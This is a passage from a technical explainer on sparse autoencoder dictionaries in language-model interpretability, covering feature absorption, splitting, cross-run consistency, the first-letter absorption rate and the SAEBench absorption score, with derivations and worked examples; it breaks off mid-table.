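# Measuring absorption, splitting and run-to-run consistency in sparse autoencoder dictionaries

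## Sparse dictionaries and three ways they can mislead

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, interpret these directions as concepts, such as French text or legal language. They use them to detect what a language model is processing, steer its output and trace which concepts contributed to an answer. These uses assume that the dictionary matches the concepts the network represents, but the match is often only partial.

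Dictionaries are needed because of how networks store information. At each layer, a language model turns every token (a word or a fragment of one) into a list of numbers called the activation vector. A single entry, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a concept that the network represents, typically as a direction in the space of activation vectors. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others.

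Overlap does little harm when each feature is absent from most inputs. Two features can even share one dimension, with one pushing the number above zero and the other below it. As long as they seldom occur together, the sign identifies which is present. Shi and colleagues report that a decoder with a simple nonlinearity recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The neuron itself responds to both, which is why looking at it alone is uninformative. (Superposition is not the only possible cause. Perpendicular feature directions that happen not to line up with the neurons produce the same mixed responses.)

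### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ and processes it in two steps:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The first step is the encoder. It compares $x$ with each row of the matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, and the ReLU function replaces every negative result with zero. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent, the basic unit of the SAE, and a latent fires when its entry is above zero. The decoder then adds up the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, one per latent, each scaled by how strongly its latent fired. The result $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the training loss of the standard design as

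$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all latent activations, which drives most of them to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. Training also holds the decoder columns at a fixed length, because otherwise shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns in proportion would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

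Latents are learned without labels, and people interpret them afterwards, usually by reading the passages on which they fire most strongly. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, therefore use "latent" only for what the SAE has learned and distinguish it from the conceptual features that the network may contain. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat a latent's encoder as a detector and its decoder direction as the better estimate of the feature, because a good detector must also discount whatever overlaps with its target.

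An SAE's width is its number of latents. Its L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs from the Qwen team, the SAEs for one model with 4,096-dimensional activation vectors have a width of about 65,000 and an L0 of 50 or 100.

The basic design has several common variants. The original pairs ReLU with an L1 penalty, which also shrinks activations below their proper size. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each input. BatchTopK makes the same selection across a batch of inputs, so complicated inputs can use more latents than simple ones. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets any activation below it to zero. Matryoshka SAEs train nested portions of the dictionary, each of which must reconstruct the input using only its own latents. This discourages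 general latents from staying inactive on inputs where specialised latents could cover the same feature.

### Tools for checking a latent against a concept

The simplest way to compare two directions $a$ and $b$ is by their cosine similarity, $a \cdot b / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite, regardless of their lengths.

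A linear probe is a classifier, usually a logistic regression, that a researcher trains on activation vectors labelled for some concept. Its weight vector stands in for the concept's direction in comparisons. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

A $k$-sparse probe may use only the $k$ most useful SAE latents. To choose them, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, first train a probe with a penalty on its weights, then keep the latents with the largest weights. Karvonen and colleagues instead rank latents by the difference between their average activation on positive and negative examples. Either way, the selected latents count as the SAE's main latents for the concept.

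Precision and recall together describe how well a latent detects a concept. Precision is the share of its firings that are correct, and recall is the share of the concept's cases on which it fires. Suppose that 100 passages in a test set mention a mammal, and a latent fires on 80 passages, 76 of which mention one. Its precision is 0.95 and its recall is 0.76. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 0.84 here. Researchers usually inspect a latent by reading its strongest activations, which gives some evidence about its precision but none about its recall. In SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B model, Chanin and colleagues found that latents for a word's first letter tended to have high precision and low recall when L0 was low, and low precision and high recall when L0 was high.

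Ablation tests whether a latent affects the model's output. The researcher sets the latent's activation to zero, passes the altered reconstruction to the rest of the model and records the change in output, for example in the score of the correct answer relative to the wrong ones. The researcher also adds back the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that any change comes from the latent alone.

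### Use and criticism in 2025 and 2026

SAEs remain in wide use. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, with widths of up to a million latents, and Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) offers an online demonstration. *Qwen-Scope*, which appeared in May 2026, provides SAEs for seven models. The Qwen team used them for steering, benchmark analysis and training, for instance to stop a model from switching to Chinese in the middle of an English answer.

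Simple supervised methods have beaten SAEs on several tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built on SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 classification datasets, under four conditions in which an interpretable dictionary ought to help: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test inputs unlike the training inputs. In all four, logistic regression on the raw activations did better on average. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar result when detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). A single SAE latent could not fit even the training examples, and a probe on about 20 latents fitted them but generalised distinctly worse than the linear probe.

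*AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering. Jørgensen and Hansen have since improved SAE steering by using labelled data to pick the latents. Their results came close to those of LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but were still worse than plain prompting.

As a result, Google DeepMind's team has made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though it does not call SAEs useless. These comparisons measure usefulness, and researchers cannot tell from a poor score alone what caused it. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case their SAE was working as intended, or that the model may represent the concept but the SAE learned it badly. Telling such cases apart requires measuring specific faults in the dictionary.

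### Absorption, splitting and disagreement between runs

Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent's decoder direction already includes the general direction. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of pigs and mammals. Every pig is a mammal, so in a faithful SAE both a "mammal" latent and a "pig" latent would fire on a passage about pigs. In an SAE with absorption, only the "pig" latent fires, because its decoder direction includes the mammal direction. The "mammal" latent has in effect become a latent for mammals other than pigs.

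Someone who uses the "mammal" latent as a detector will miss every pig and have little warning, because the passages on which it does fire are all about mammals. The gaps also tend to look arbitrary, so they are hard to predict. Chanin and colleagues see the greatest danger where a user needs a latent to track a behaviour completely, as with bias or deception. The gaps also complicate circuit tracing, which explains a model's answer as a chain of effects from latent to latent. On a prompt about pigs, the "mammal" latent has no effect, and a "pig" latent appears in the trace instead. A full account of how the model handles mammals may then need many more latents than expected.

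Splitting occurs when several latents in a wide SAE divide up a concept that a single latent represents in a narrower one. For example, separate latents for algebra and geometry might replace a single "mathematics" latent. Chanin and colleagues do not consider this a fault in itself, since the parts remain easy to recognise and the finer division is sometimes more useful. It causes problems when the user is unaware of it. A detector built on the algebra latent alone misses geometry. In a circuit, the effect of mathematics is spread over several latents, and tracing methods may omit some of them because they commonly discard latents whose effect falls below a threshold.

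The remaining distortion appears only when somebody trains the SAE more than once. A seed sets the random numbers that training starts from, and two SAEs with the same data and settings but different seeds can learn different directions. One run might produce a latent for apologies, while another produces latents for regret and for formal letters but none specifically for apologies. Cross-run consistency is the degree to which different runs learn the same directions. When it is low, a detector that worked in one run may have no counterpart after retraining, and a circuit traced through one dictionary may be only one of several equally accurate descriptions of the same computation.

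### Why reconstruction error and L0 do not reveal them

Developers have mostly judged SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0. A calculation shows why this test doesn't detect absorption. Let $m$ and $p$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "mammal" and "pig". A passage about a pig gives the activation vector $m + p$, and a passage about another mammal gives $m$.

| Input | Faithful dictionary | Dictionary with absorption |
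|---|---|---|
| Another mammal, $x = m$ | "mammal" fires; 1 active latent; error 0 | "mammal" fires; 1 active latent; error 0 |
| A pig, $x = m + p$ | "mammal" and "pig" fire; 2 active latents; error 0 | only "pig" fires, along $m + p$; 1 active latent; error 0 |

The encoder can easily produce the pattern in the right-hand column. If the "mammal" latent has the encoder row $m - p$, it responds with 1 to $m$ and 0 to $m + p$. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the distorted one has the lower L0, so a developer who compared them on reconstruction and L0 would choose it. Training also pushes toward absorption, which Chanin and colleagues prove lowers the loss in such hierarchies.

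Splitting can also leave the reconstruction and the L0 unchanged. This happens when two latents share one decoder direction and each fires on half of the cases that a single latent used to cover. Nor does an error computed on one dictionary show what another run would have learned. Karvonen and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which an SAE of infinite width could reconstruct everything with an L0 of 1, in effect by keeping a separate latent for every possible input, but would explain nothing about the model.

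### Substitutes for the true features

We can't check a language model's dictionary for these distortions by comparing it with the model's true features, because nobody knows what those features are. Smith and colleagues doubt that a definite set of them exists. Without this ground truth, there is no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, as McDougall and colleagues report. Every metric for the three distortions therefore relies on a substitute for the true features.

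The most common substitute is a set of labelled concepts. A researcher picks a property with a checkable answer, such as the first letter of a word, trains a probe for it and treats the probe's direction as the feature. The original absorption rate and the absorption score in SAEBench, a public suite of eight SAE evaluations, both work this way. The approach covers only concepts that somebody has labelled, and it assumes that the model represents each one as a single feature, which remained unclear for harmful intent.

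Researchers can check a dictionary without labels by training another SAE with a different seed and comparing the decoder directions by cosine similarity. They summarise the comparison in scores such as the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) or the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). A high score does not rule out absorption, because the training loss favours it and both runs can contain the same distortion.

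Synthetic data provide a known ground truth but are less realistic than activations from a language model. The researcher invents the features, decides when each one is present, adds up their directions to make artificial activation vectors, and checks whether an SAE recovers the features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is one such benchmark, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. On its 4,096 most frequent features, linear probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design peaked at about 0.88. The shortfall that Kantamneni and colleagues saw in language models therefore also appears when the correct answer is known, so noisy labels cannot explain it away. But the features in synthetic data are linear directions by construction, and results carry over to a language model only to the extent that the invented features resemble the model's own.

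## The original absorption rate: spelling and ablation

In the example of pigs and mammals, a faithful dictionary and a distorted one reconstruct every input equally well. Chanin and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) connected the two dictionaries by a continuous path and proved that the training loss falls all the way along it towards the distorted one. They then measured absorption in language models on a task with unambiguous answers, naming the first letter of a word.

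### Why the loss rewards absorption

Take a parent feature with direction $f_1$, such as "starts with S", and a child feature with direction $f_2$, such as "is the word *short*". The directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and the child never occurs without the parent. That leaves three possible inputs: $f_1 + f_2$ with probability $p_{11}$, $f_1$ alone with probability $p_{10}$, and neither. Two latents handle these inputs, with weights that depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

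| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

At $\delta = 0$ each latent matches its own feature. At $\delta = 1$ absorption is complete.

When the input is $f_1$, the parent latent responds with 1 and the child latent with 0, so the reconstruction is exact. When the input is $f_1 + f_2$, the parent latent responds with $1-\delta$ and the child latent with 1. The decoder then returns

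$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The terms in $\delta$ cancel, so the reconstruction error is zero however much absorption there is. The L1 penalty does depend on $\delta$. The two latents' activations add up to $2-\delta$ when the child is present and to 1 when only the parent is, which gives an average sparsity cost of

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

The derivative of the sparsity penalty with respect to $\delta$ is $-p_{11}$, so more absorption always lowers the penalty as long as the child ever occurs. Suppose the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. The penalty then falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption, with no loss of accuracy.

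Training a real SAE normally holds every decoder column at length 1, but the child latent's column here has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. If the column is shortened to length 1, the child latent can compensate by firing at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of 1. The sparsity penalty at full absorption is then $0.05\sqrt{2} + 0.20$, or about 0.27. The reduction is smaller, but the penalty still falls all the way from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$.

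The proof compares dictionaries within a single family of weights. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) removes that restriction by giving a condition for two latents to coexist at any optimum of the loss, whatever their directions. Minus the cosine similarity of their directions must lie within the range of values that one latent takes while the other is off, after centring and rescaling. Every labrador is a dog, so a "labrador" latent is always off when a "dog" latent is off. The range therefore shrinks to the single value −1, and only identical directions satisfy the condition. A faithful pair of parent and child latents is unstable at every other angle. Absorption makes the pair stable because the "dog" latent then fires only on dogs that aren't labradors, so the two latents never fire together.

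Dorrell's theory lets the activations take any non-negative values, while a real SAE has to compute them with its encoder. Even so, an SAE trained on GPT-2 small behaved as the theory predicts. Among about 3,700 frequently active latents, no pair violated the condition on the kind of text used for training, though violations appeared on French and German text and on code. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that hierarchies among concepts produce absorption patterns at partial minima of the training loss, where changing any one block of weights alone does not reduce the loss.

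However, training does not always reach the theoretical optimum. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 standard SAEs on synthetic data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, in some cases with every feature belonging to a parent–child pair. None recovered the full dictionary, and none contained a latent that met the criterion for merging two features. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but the latents fired 10 to 28 times as densely as the true features, and most stayed far from any true direction. A further 3,300 runs with a more usual training method also produced no recoveries and no merges. The conditions were harsh, with four times as many features as dimensions and up to about eight active at once. Even so, the result means that the derivation shows only what the loss rewards, and experiments are needed to show when absorption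 develops.

### Absorption in small trained SAEs

Training does produce absorption in an easier setting. Chanin and colleagues gave four features perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million sums of these directions. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

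The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only alongside the common one, still on 5% of inputs, which gives the same probabilities as the worked example above. The parent latent kept the correct decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the child feature was present, and the child latent's decoder direction became a mixture of both features. The two unrelated features were unaffected.

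In a second version of the experiment, the parent feature's magnitude varied from input to input, as it probably does in language models. The table shows sample activations. The fixed-magnitude rows come from *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up post on the same experiment, and the other rows come from the paper.

| Setting | Parent's true magnitude | Child's true magnitude | Parent latent | Child latent |
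|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed magnitudes | 1.00 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Fixed magnitudes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Varying parent | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Varying parent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Varying parent | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| Varying parent | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

When feature magnitudes are fixed, the child latent fires at about $\sqrt{2}$, as the derivation predicts for full absorption with a decoder column of length 1. When the parent's magnitude varies, the parent latent still fires when both features are present, but only weakly. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. In their explanation, the absorbing latent adds parent and child in a fixed ratio, so it can't follow changes in the parent's magnitude, and the parent latent fires to make up the difference.

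The figures in the table fit a $\delta$ of about 0.78. The child latent then fires at $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2} \approx 1.27$ and supplies 0.78 of the parent direction. The parent latent adds the remaining 0.22 when the parent's magnitude is 1.00, and 0.12 when it is 0.90. At 0.75 the child latent supplies slightly too much, so the parent latent does not fire. A small change in magnitude can therefore determine whether the parent latent fires, which helps to explain why its gaps look arbitrary.

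Absorption can also occur without a strict hierarchy. In another run, 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent. When both features were present, the parent latent fired at 0.61 with a weak L1 penalty and did not fire at all with a penalty four times as large. Absorption also occurred with more features than dimensions, and in a BatchTopK SAE, where covering two features with one latent lets another latent fire.

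These experiments also suggested a remedy. Absorption requires an encoder row that subtracts the child and a decoder column that doesn't, so forcing each latent to use the same weights for both should prevent it. This worked in the toy models, but *Broken Latents*, a later post in the series, reports that SAEs with shared weights still appeared to show absorption on Gemma 2 2B. It also reports that the remedy fails in toy settings with fewer latents than features.

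### First letters and the word "short"

Detecting absorption in a language model requires knowing when a latent should have fired, which for most concepts is a matter of judgement. First letters avoid this problem because a simple program can label every token correctly. They also provide a hierarchy, since any latent for a particular word is a child of that word's first letter. The model has to learn which letter each token starts with, because it receives whole tokens rather than individual letters. Gemma 2 2B names first letters reliably for tokens of any length, though it spells whole tokens less accurately as they get longer.

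Chanin and colleagues used prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unsolved one. They recorded the activation vector at the unsolved word from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of the model adds its output. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and kept the rest for testing. The SAEs came mainly from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for the Gemma 2 models.

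One of these SAEs, from layer 3, has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead, and also fires on other forms of the word, such as "SHORT".

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the other S words, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 normally would.

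The researchers used ablation to check that the model relies on this contribution. They scored its answer by

$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l]$$

where $g[l]$ is the logit for the letter $l$ (the model's raw score for giving that letter as its answer) and $y$ is the correct letter. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered $m$ by more than 6. No other latent had an effect above 0.5.

After this result, it was still unclear which part of latent 1085 mattered, since its direction presumably also carries the meaning of "short". The researchers removed the part of its decoder direction that lay along the probe and repeated the ablation, and the large effect disappeared. The model's answer therefore depended on the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent, which is strong evidence for absorption in this case.

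One reader of the authors' online summary asked why this should count as a fault, suggesting that latent 6510 might simply detect "starts with S, except for *short*" and that people had described it wrongly. The authors replied that such exceptions make SAEs harder to use however the latent is described, and that they interfere with circuit tracing.

Chanin and colleagues defend comparing an SAE trained without labels with a probe trained on exactly this task. They tested only latents that already looked like first-letter detectors, and they argue that a latent should behave as its activations suggest. They also checked that these latents influence the model's answer, by silencing the latent for the correct letter and activating the one for another letter. With the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, this often changed the answer, though some words switched completely and others didn't change at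 all.

Spelling may also be too unusual a task to represent other concepts. The original paper predicted the same pattern wherever a common feature accompanies rarer ones, such as a feature for nouns and features for particular animals, but had not tested this. kubadvorak's *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* later reported an absorption rate of zero for capitalisation.

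### Computing the rate

The absorption rate turns the investigation of "short" into a procedure that a researcher can run on every letter and every SAE:

1. Train a linear probe for the letter on the model's activations.
2. Find the SAE's main latents for the letter with a $k$-sparse probe. Usually there is one, but a further latent joins the group if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, the sign of a split.
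3. Collect the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, draw a random sample of 200.
4. Estimate, for each of these tokens, how much every active latent contributes to the score $m$.
5. Count the token as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect passes two tests. Its cosine similarity with the probe must exceed 0.025, and its effect must be at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.
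6. Divide the number of cases by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{cases of absorption}}{\text{true positives of the probe}}$$

The fourth step uses integrated gradients because setting the latents to zero one at a time would require a separate run of the model for each. This approximation adds up the slope of $m$ with respect to each latent as the activations rise from a baseline to their actual values.

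Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words that start with S. The main latents do not activate on 150 of them, and 60 of those pass both tests. The absorption rate is 6%, even though the main latents missed 15% of the words. The other 90 misses may have another cause, or they may be absorption that the tests were too strict to detect.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting cases by hand, and in an appendix they give the ranges within which they expect similar results. For cosine similarity, almost any threshold between 0 and 0.05 should work. This threshold mainly discards latents unrelated to the letter before the ablation step, which takes more compute. Typical absorbing latents score between 0.05 and 0.15. For the lead over the next latent, Chanin and colleagues consider any threshold from 0.5 to 3.0 suitable.

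The evidence for absorption comes almost entirely from the ablation effect, and in particular from one latent having a much larger effect than all the others. The cosine similarity threshold of 0.025 adds little, because roughly one random direction in nine would exceed it by chance. Gemma 2 2B has activation vectors of 2,304 dimensions, where the cosine similarity between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 0.02.

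The score $m$ subtracts the mean of the wrong letters' logits. Subtracting the highest of them instead would also detect when the model had become confident in a wrong answer. In layers 0 to 3, the two versions gave nearly identical curves, with slightly lower absorption rates for the mean.

### Results by width and sparsity

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. They computed the rate for layers 0 to 17 of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The rate was higher in the wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0.

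Both trends fit the explanation from the training loss. A wider SAE has room for more latents for single words, each of which can absorb a first letter. A lower L0 means stronger pressure to use few latents, which in the toy model turned partial absorption into full absorption. But raising L0 does not solve the problem, because letter latents lose precision at a high L0, and a latent with a low absorption rate there may detect its letter poorly. Absorption also occurred in latents with high recall.

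No SAE latent matched the linear probe's F1 score on this task. On average, the letter latents did best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 differed between letters, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 available. Absorption rates also varied widely between letters, and the most affected letters differed between SAEs. No single width and L0 would therefore make all the letter latents reliable.

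Most of the absorbing latents correspond to a single word. In the online discussion, co-author Joseph Bloom described an exception, a latent for "assistance" that also fires weakly on "help" and had absorbed both "starts with A" and "starts with H".

The 2024 version of the paper covered only JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, so the results might have been peculiar to that model or that design. For the later version, the team trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. These SAEs, with an L0 of 25 to 50 for Qwen2 and 27 to 110 for Llama, also showed absorption. Absorption is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Gemma Scope, although all three models are small and the task was the same.

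### What the rate misses

The rate can't measure absorption after about layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, which excludes the last eight of its 26 layers. The model first gathers information about a word at that word's position in the prompt. Around layer 18, attention copies the first letter to the final position, where the model gives its answer. After that, changing the activation at the word's own position has almost no effect on the output, so no latent there can pass the ablation test. The rate would therefore be zero in these layers even if absorption continued there, as Chanin and colleagues believe it does.

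Ablation also limits the choice of concepts, because the researcher needs a prompt that reliably makes the model answer with a single token. The calculations are slow as well. The original paper proposes an alternative, which is to measure how much of the probe direction each latent contributes to the reconstruction. This works at any layer but, unlike ablation, provides no evidence that the model uses that contribution. SAEBench later adopted a projection-based score, which *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes as more consistent across layers.

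Within the layers it covers, the rate misses absorption by several latents at once. Suppose two latents share the "starts with S" direction on some word, with ablation effects of 3.0 and 2.5. Together they account for the model's answer, but the larger effect leads by only 0.5, so the word does not count. The paper describes a variant that adds up the contributions of several latents, but does not use it because it requires a limit on the number of latents, which is hard to set in a principled way.

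Partial absorption does not count either, because the rule requires that the main latents not fire at all. In the toy model with a varying parent, a parent latent that fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 would be counted as intact, even though the child latent supplied most of the parent's direction. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in real SAEs, where the main latent fired weakly on some words and a second latent also represented the letter. A looser rule could allow the main latents to contribute a little. They consider the looser rule better for estimating the total amount of absorption and the strict one better for judging a latent as a detector, since a detector fails when its latent does not fire.

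They accept that the rate underestimates absorption and call it a "reasonable conservative baseline". They wanted to show that absorption exists in real SAEs, so they preferred missing doubtful cases to including false ones. Strict tests suit this aim because a word that passes them is hard to explain by anything other than absorption.

The rate is a lower bound only if the search for main latents has found all the legitimate ones. In one Gemma Scope SAE, one latent responds to words with a lowercase "l" and another to words with an uppercase "L", which is a harmless split. If the search had picked only the lowercase latent, the uppercase one could have passed both tests on words with an uppercase "L", and the rate would have included the split as absorption.

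A lower bound is also less useful for comparing SAEs than for proving that absorption exists. If one SAE's letter latents don't fire on 5% of words, and another's fire at a fifth of their proper strength on 30%, the second SAE would get the better absorption rate, even though the letter direction has moved into other latents on far more words.

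## The SAEBench absorption score

The original rate counts a word only if its main latents don't fire at all and one other latent dominates the effect on the model's answer. The SAEBench score drops both requirements. It estimates what share of a letter's direction comes from latents other than the main ones, so it can also capture cases where a main latent fires weakly or several latents absorb a letter together.

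Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to add tests closer to what users need from a dictionary than reconstruction at a given sparsity, which remains one of its eight evaluations. In another, a language model describes a latent from examples and then predicts where it fires. Sparse probing tests how well one or a few latents detect a labelled concept, such as a profession, and the absorption score covers first letters. The remaining four test whether altering latents can remove knowledge of dangerous biology, change one fact about a city or person without changing others, remove gender from a classifier of professions, and disable the detector for one class without harming those for other classes.

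SAEBench trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs as baselines. Five are the ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs described earlier. The other two are Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and P-anneal SAEs, whose sparsity penalty shifts during training from the L1 sum towards a count of active latents. The widths are about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, and the target L0 values range from 20 to 640. The activations come from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in the training data cannot explain differences in the scores.

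### From ablation to projection

A benchmark should work at every layer, but the ablation test used in the original absorption rate does not. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure a latent's contribution by projecting it onto the probe's direction.

Their second reason was that, in some of the SAEs they inspected by hand, most cases of absorption were partial, involved several absorbing latents, or both, so the original rate would have missed most of the absorption in those SAEs.

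The beta version of the score, from December 2024, used projection but still classified each word as absorbed or not. As Karvonen and colleagues described it then, a word counted as absorbed if the main latents failed to detect its letter and another latent supplied at least 40% of the projection and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe. The 2025 paper replaced this yes-or-no classification with a fraction. The software still reports a measure much like the beta version's as a separate output called full absorption.

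The change leaves the score without a causal check, and kubadvorak later found a concept for which projection and ablation give different results.

### How the score works

The test words are tokens from the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space. The researcher trains a probe for each letter and searches for the letter's main latents in the same way as for the original rate, with a limit of ten per letter.

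Let $x$ be the activation vector at a test word and $p$ the direction of the probe for its first letter, scaled to length 1. The projection $x \cdot p$ is the amount of the letter's direction in the activation vector. A latent $i$ that fires with activation $z_i$ adds $z_i d_i$ to the reconstruction, where $d_i$ is its decoder direction, also of length 1. Its contribution to the letter's direction is therefore $z_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$. The score compares two sums of such contributions:

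$$C_M = \sum_{i \in M} z_i\,(d_i \cdot p), \qquad C_A = \sum_{i \in A} z_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$$

$M$ is the set of main latents and $A$ is the set of absorbing latents. A latent outside $M$ can belong to $A$ only if its contribution is positive and its cosine similarity with the probe, $d_i \cdot p$, is at least a threshold $\tau_{ps}$. If more than $A_{\max}$ latents qualify, $A$ contains only the $A_{\max}$ with the largest contributions.

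A word shows absorption if it meets three conditions:

1. The probe classifies the word correctly. If the probe can't detect the letter, it would be unfair to expect a latent to do so.
2. The main latents supply less of the letter's direction than the activation vector contains: $C_M < x \cdot p$.
3. The absorbing latents supply at least a share $\tau_{pa}$ of it: $C_A / (x \cdot p) \ge \tau_{pa}$.

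The word's score is then

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_M}$$

A word that the probe classifies correctly scores 0 if it fails the second or third condition. The SAE's score is an average over all correctly classified words. The SAEBench paper plots 1 minus this average so that higher is better, as in the suite's other evaluations.

Suppose the activation vector for "short" has a projection of 10 on the "starts with S" probe. The main latent supplies 6, and two other latents supply 3 and 0.5. The main latent supplies less than 10, so the second condition holds. If both of the other latents count as absorbing, the score is $3.5 / 9.5$, or about 0.37. If the cosine threshold excludes the weaker one, the score is $3/9$, or about 0.33. The original rate would not count this as absorption, because the main latent fired.

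The three latents contribute 9.5 of the 10. The remaining 0.5 may come from reconstruction error, the decoder's constant term $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$, or the combined effect of latents that the two sums leave out. The formula divides by 9.5 because the score measures how the SAE distributes the part of the letter's direction that these latents carry, so poor reconstruction of the letter does not by itself worsen the score.

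However, the fraction can count duplication as absorption. For example, two latents might both fire on every S word and each supply half of the direction. Once the first is chosen as a main latent, the second adds nothing to the F1 score, so the search leaves it out. The second then counts as an absorbing latent, and every S word scores 0.5 even though both latents fire on all of them. Full absorption would be zero here, which is a good reason to report both numbers.

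### Conflicting settings

The definition does not set the two thresholds or the maximum number of absorbing latents, and published accounts give different values for them. Karvonen and colleagues list a $\tau_{pa}$ of 0, a $\tau_{ps}$ of −1 and an $A_{\max}$ equal to the SAE's width. A sum of positive contributions always reaches a share of 0, no cosine similarity is below −1, and no SAE has more latents than its width, so these values filter out nothing. Every active latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing, however small the contribution.

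Without a filter, unrelated latents can produce a sizeable score. Suppose the main latent supplies 9.9 out of 10 and forty unrelated latents also fire. By chance, half of them contribute +0.1 each and the other half −0.1. These contributions cancel in the reconstruction, but the formula adds up only the positive ones. The score is $2/11.9$, or about 0.17, although the main latent is working almost perfectly.

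Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, say they follow the benchmark's scoring rule but report stricter settings. They allow at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1, and require a combined share of at least 40%. They also define full absorption, which requires that all the main latents be silent (below $10^{-8}$) and that the latent with the largest contribution supply at least 40% of the projection and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025.

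The choice matters a great deal for the example of "short":

| Rule | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
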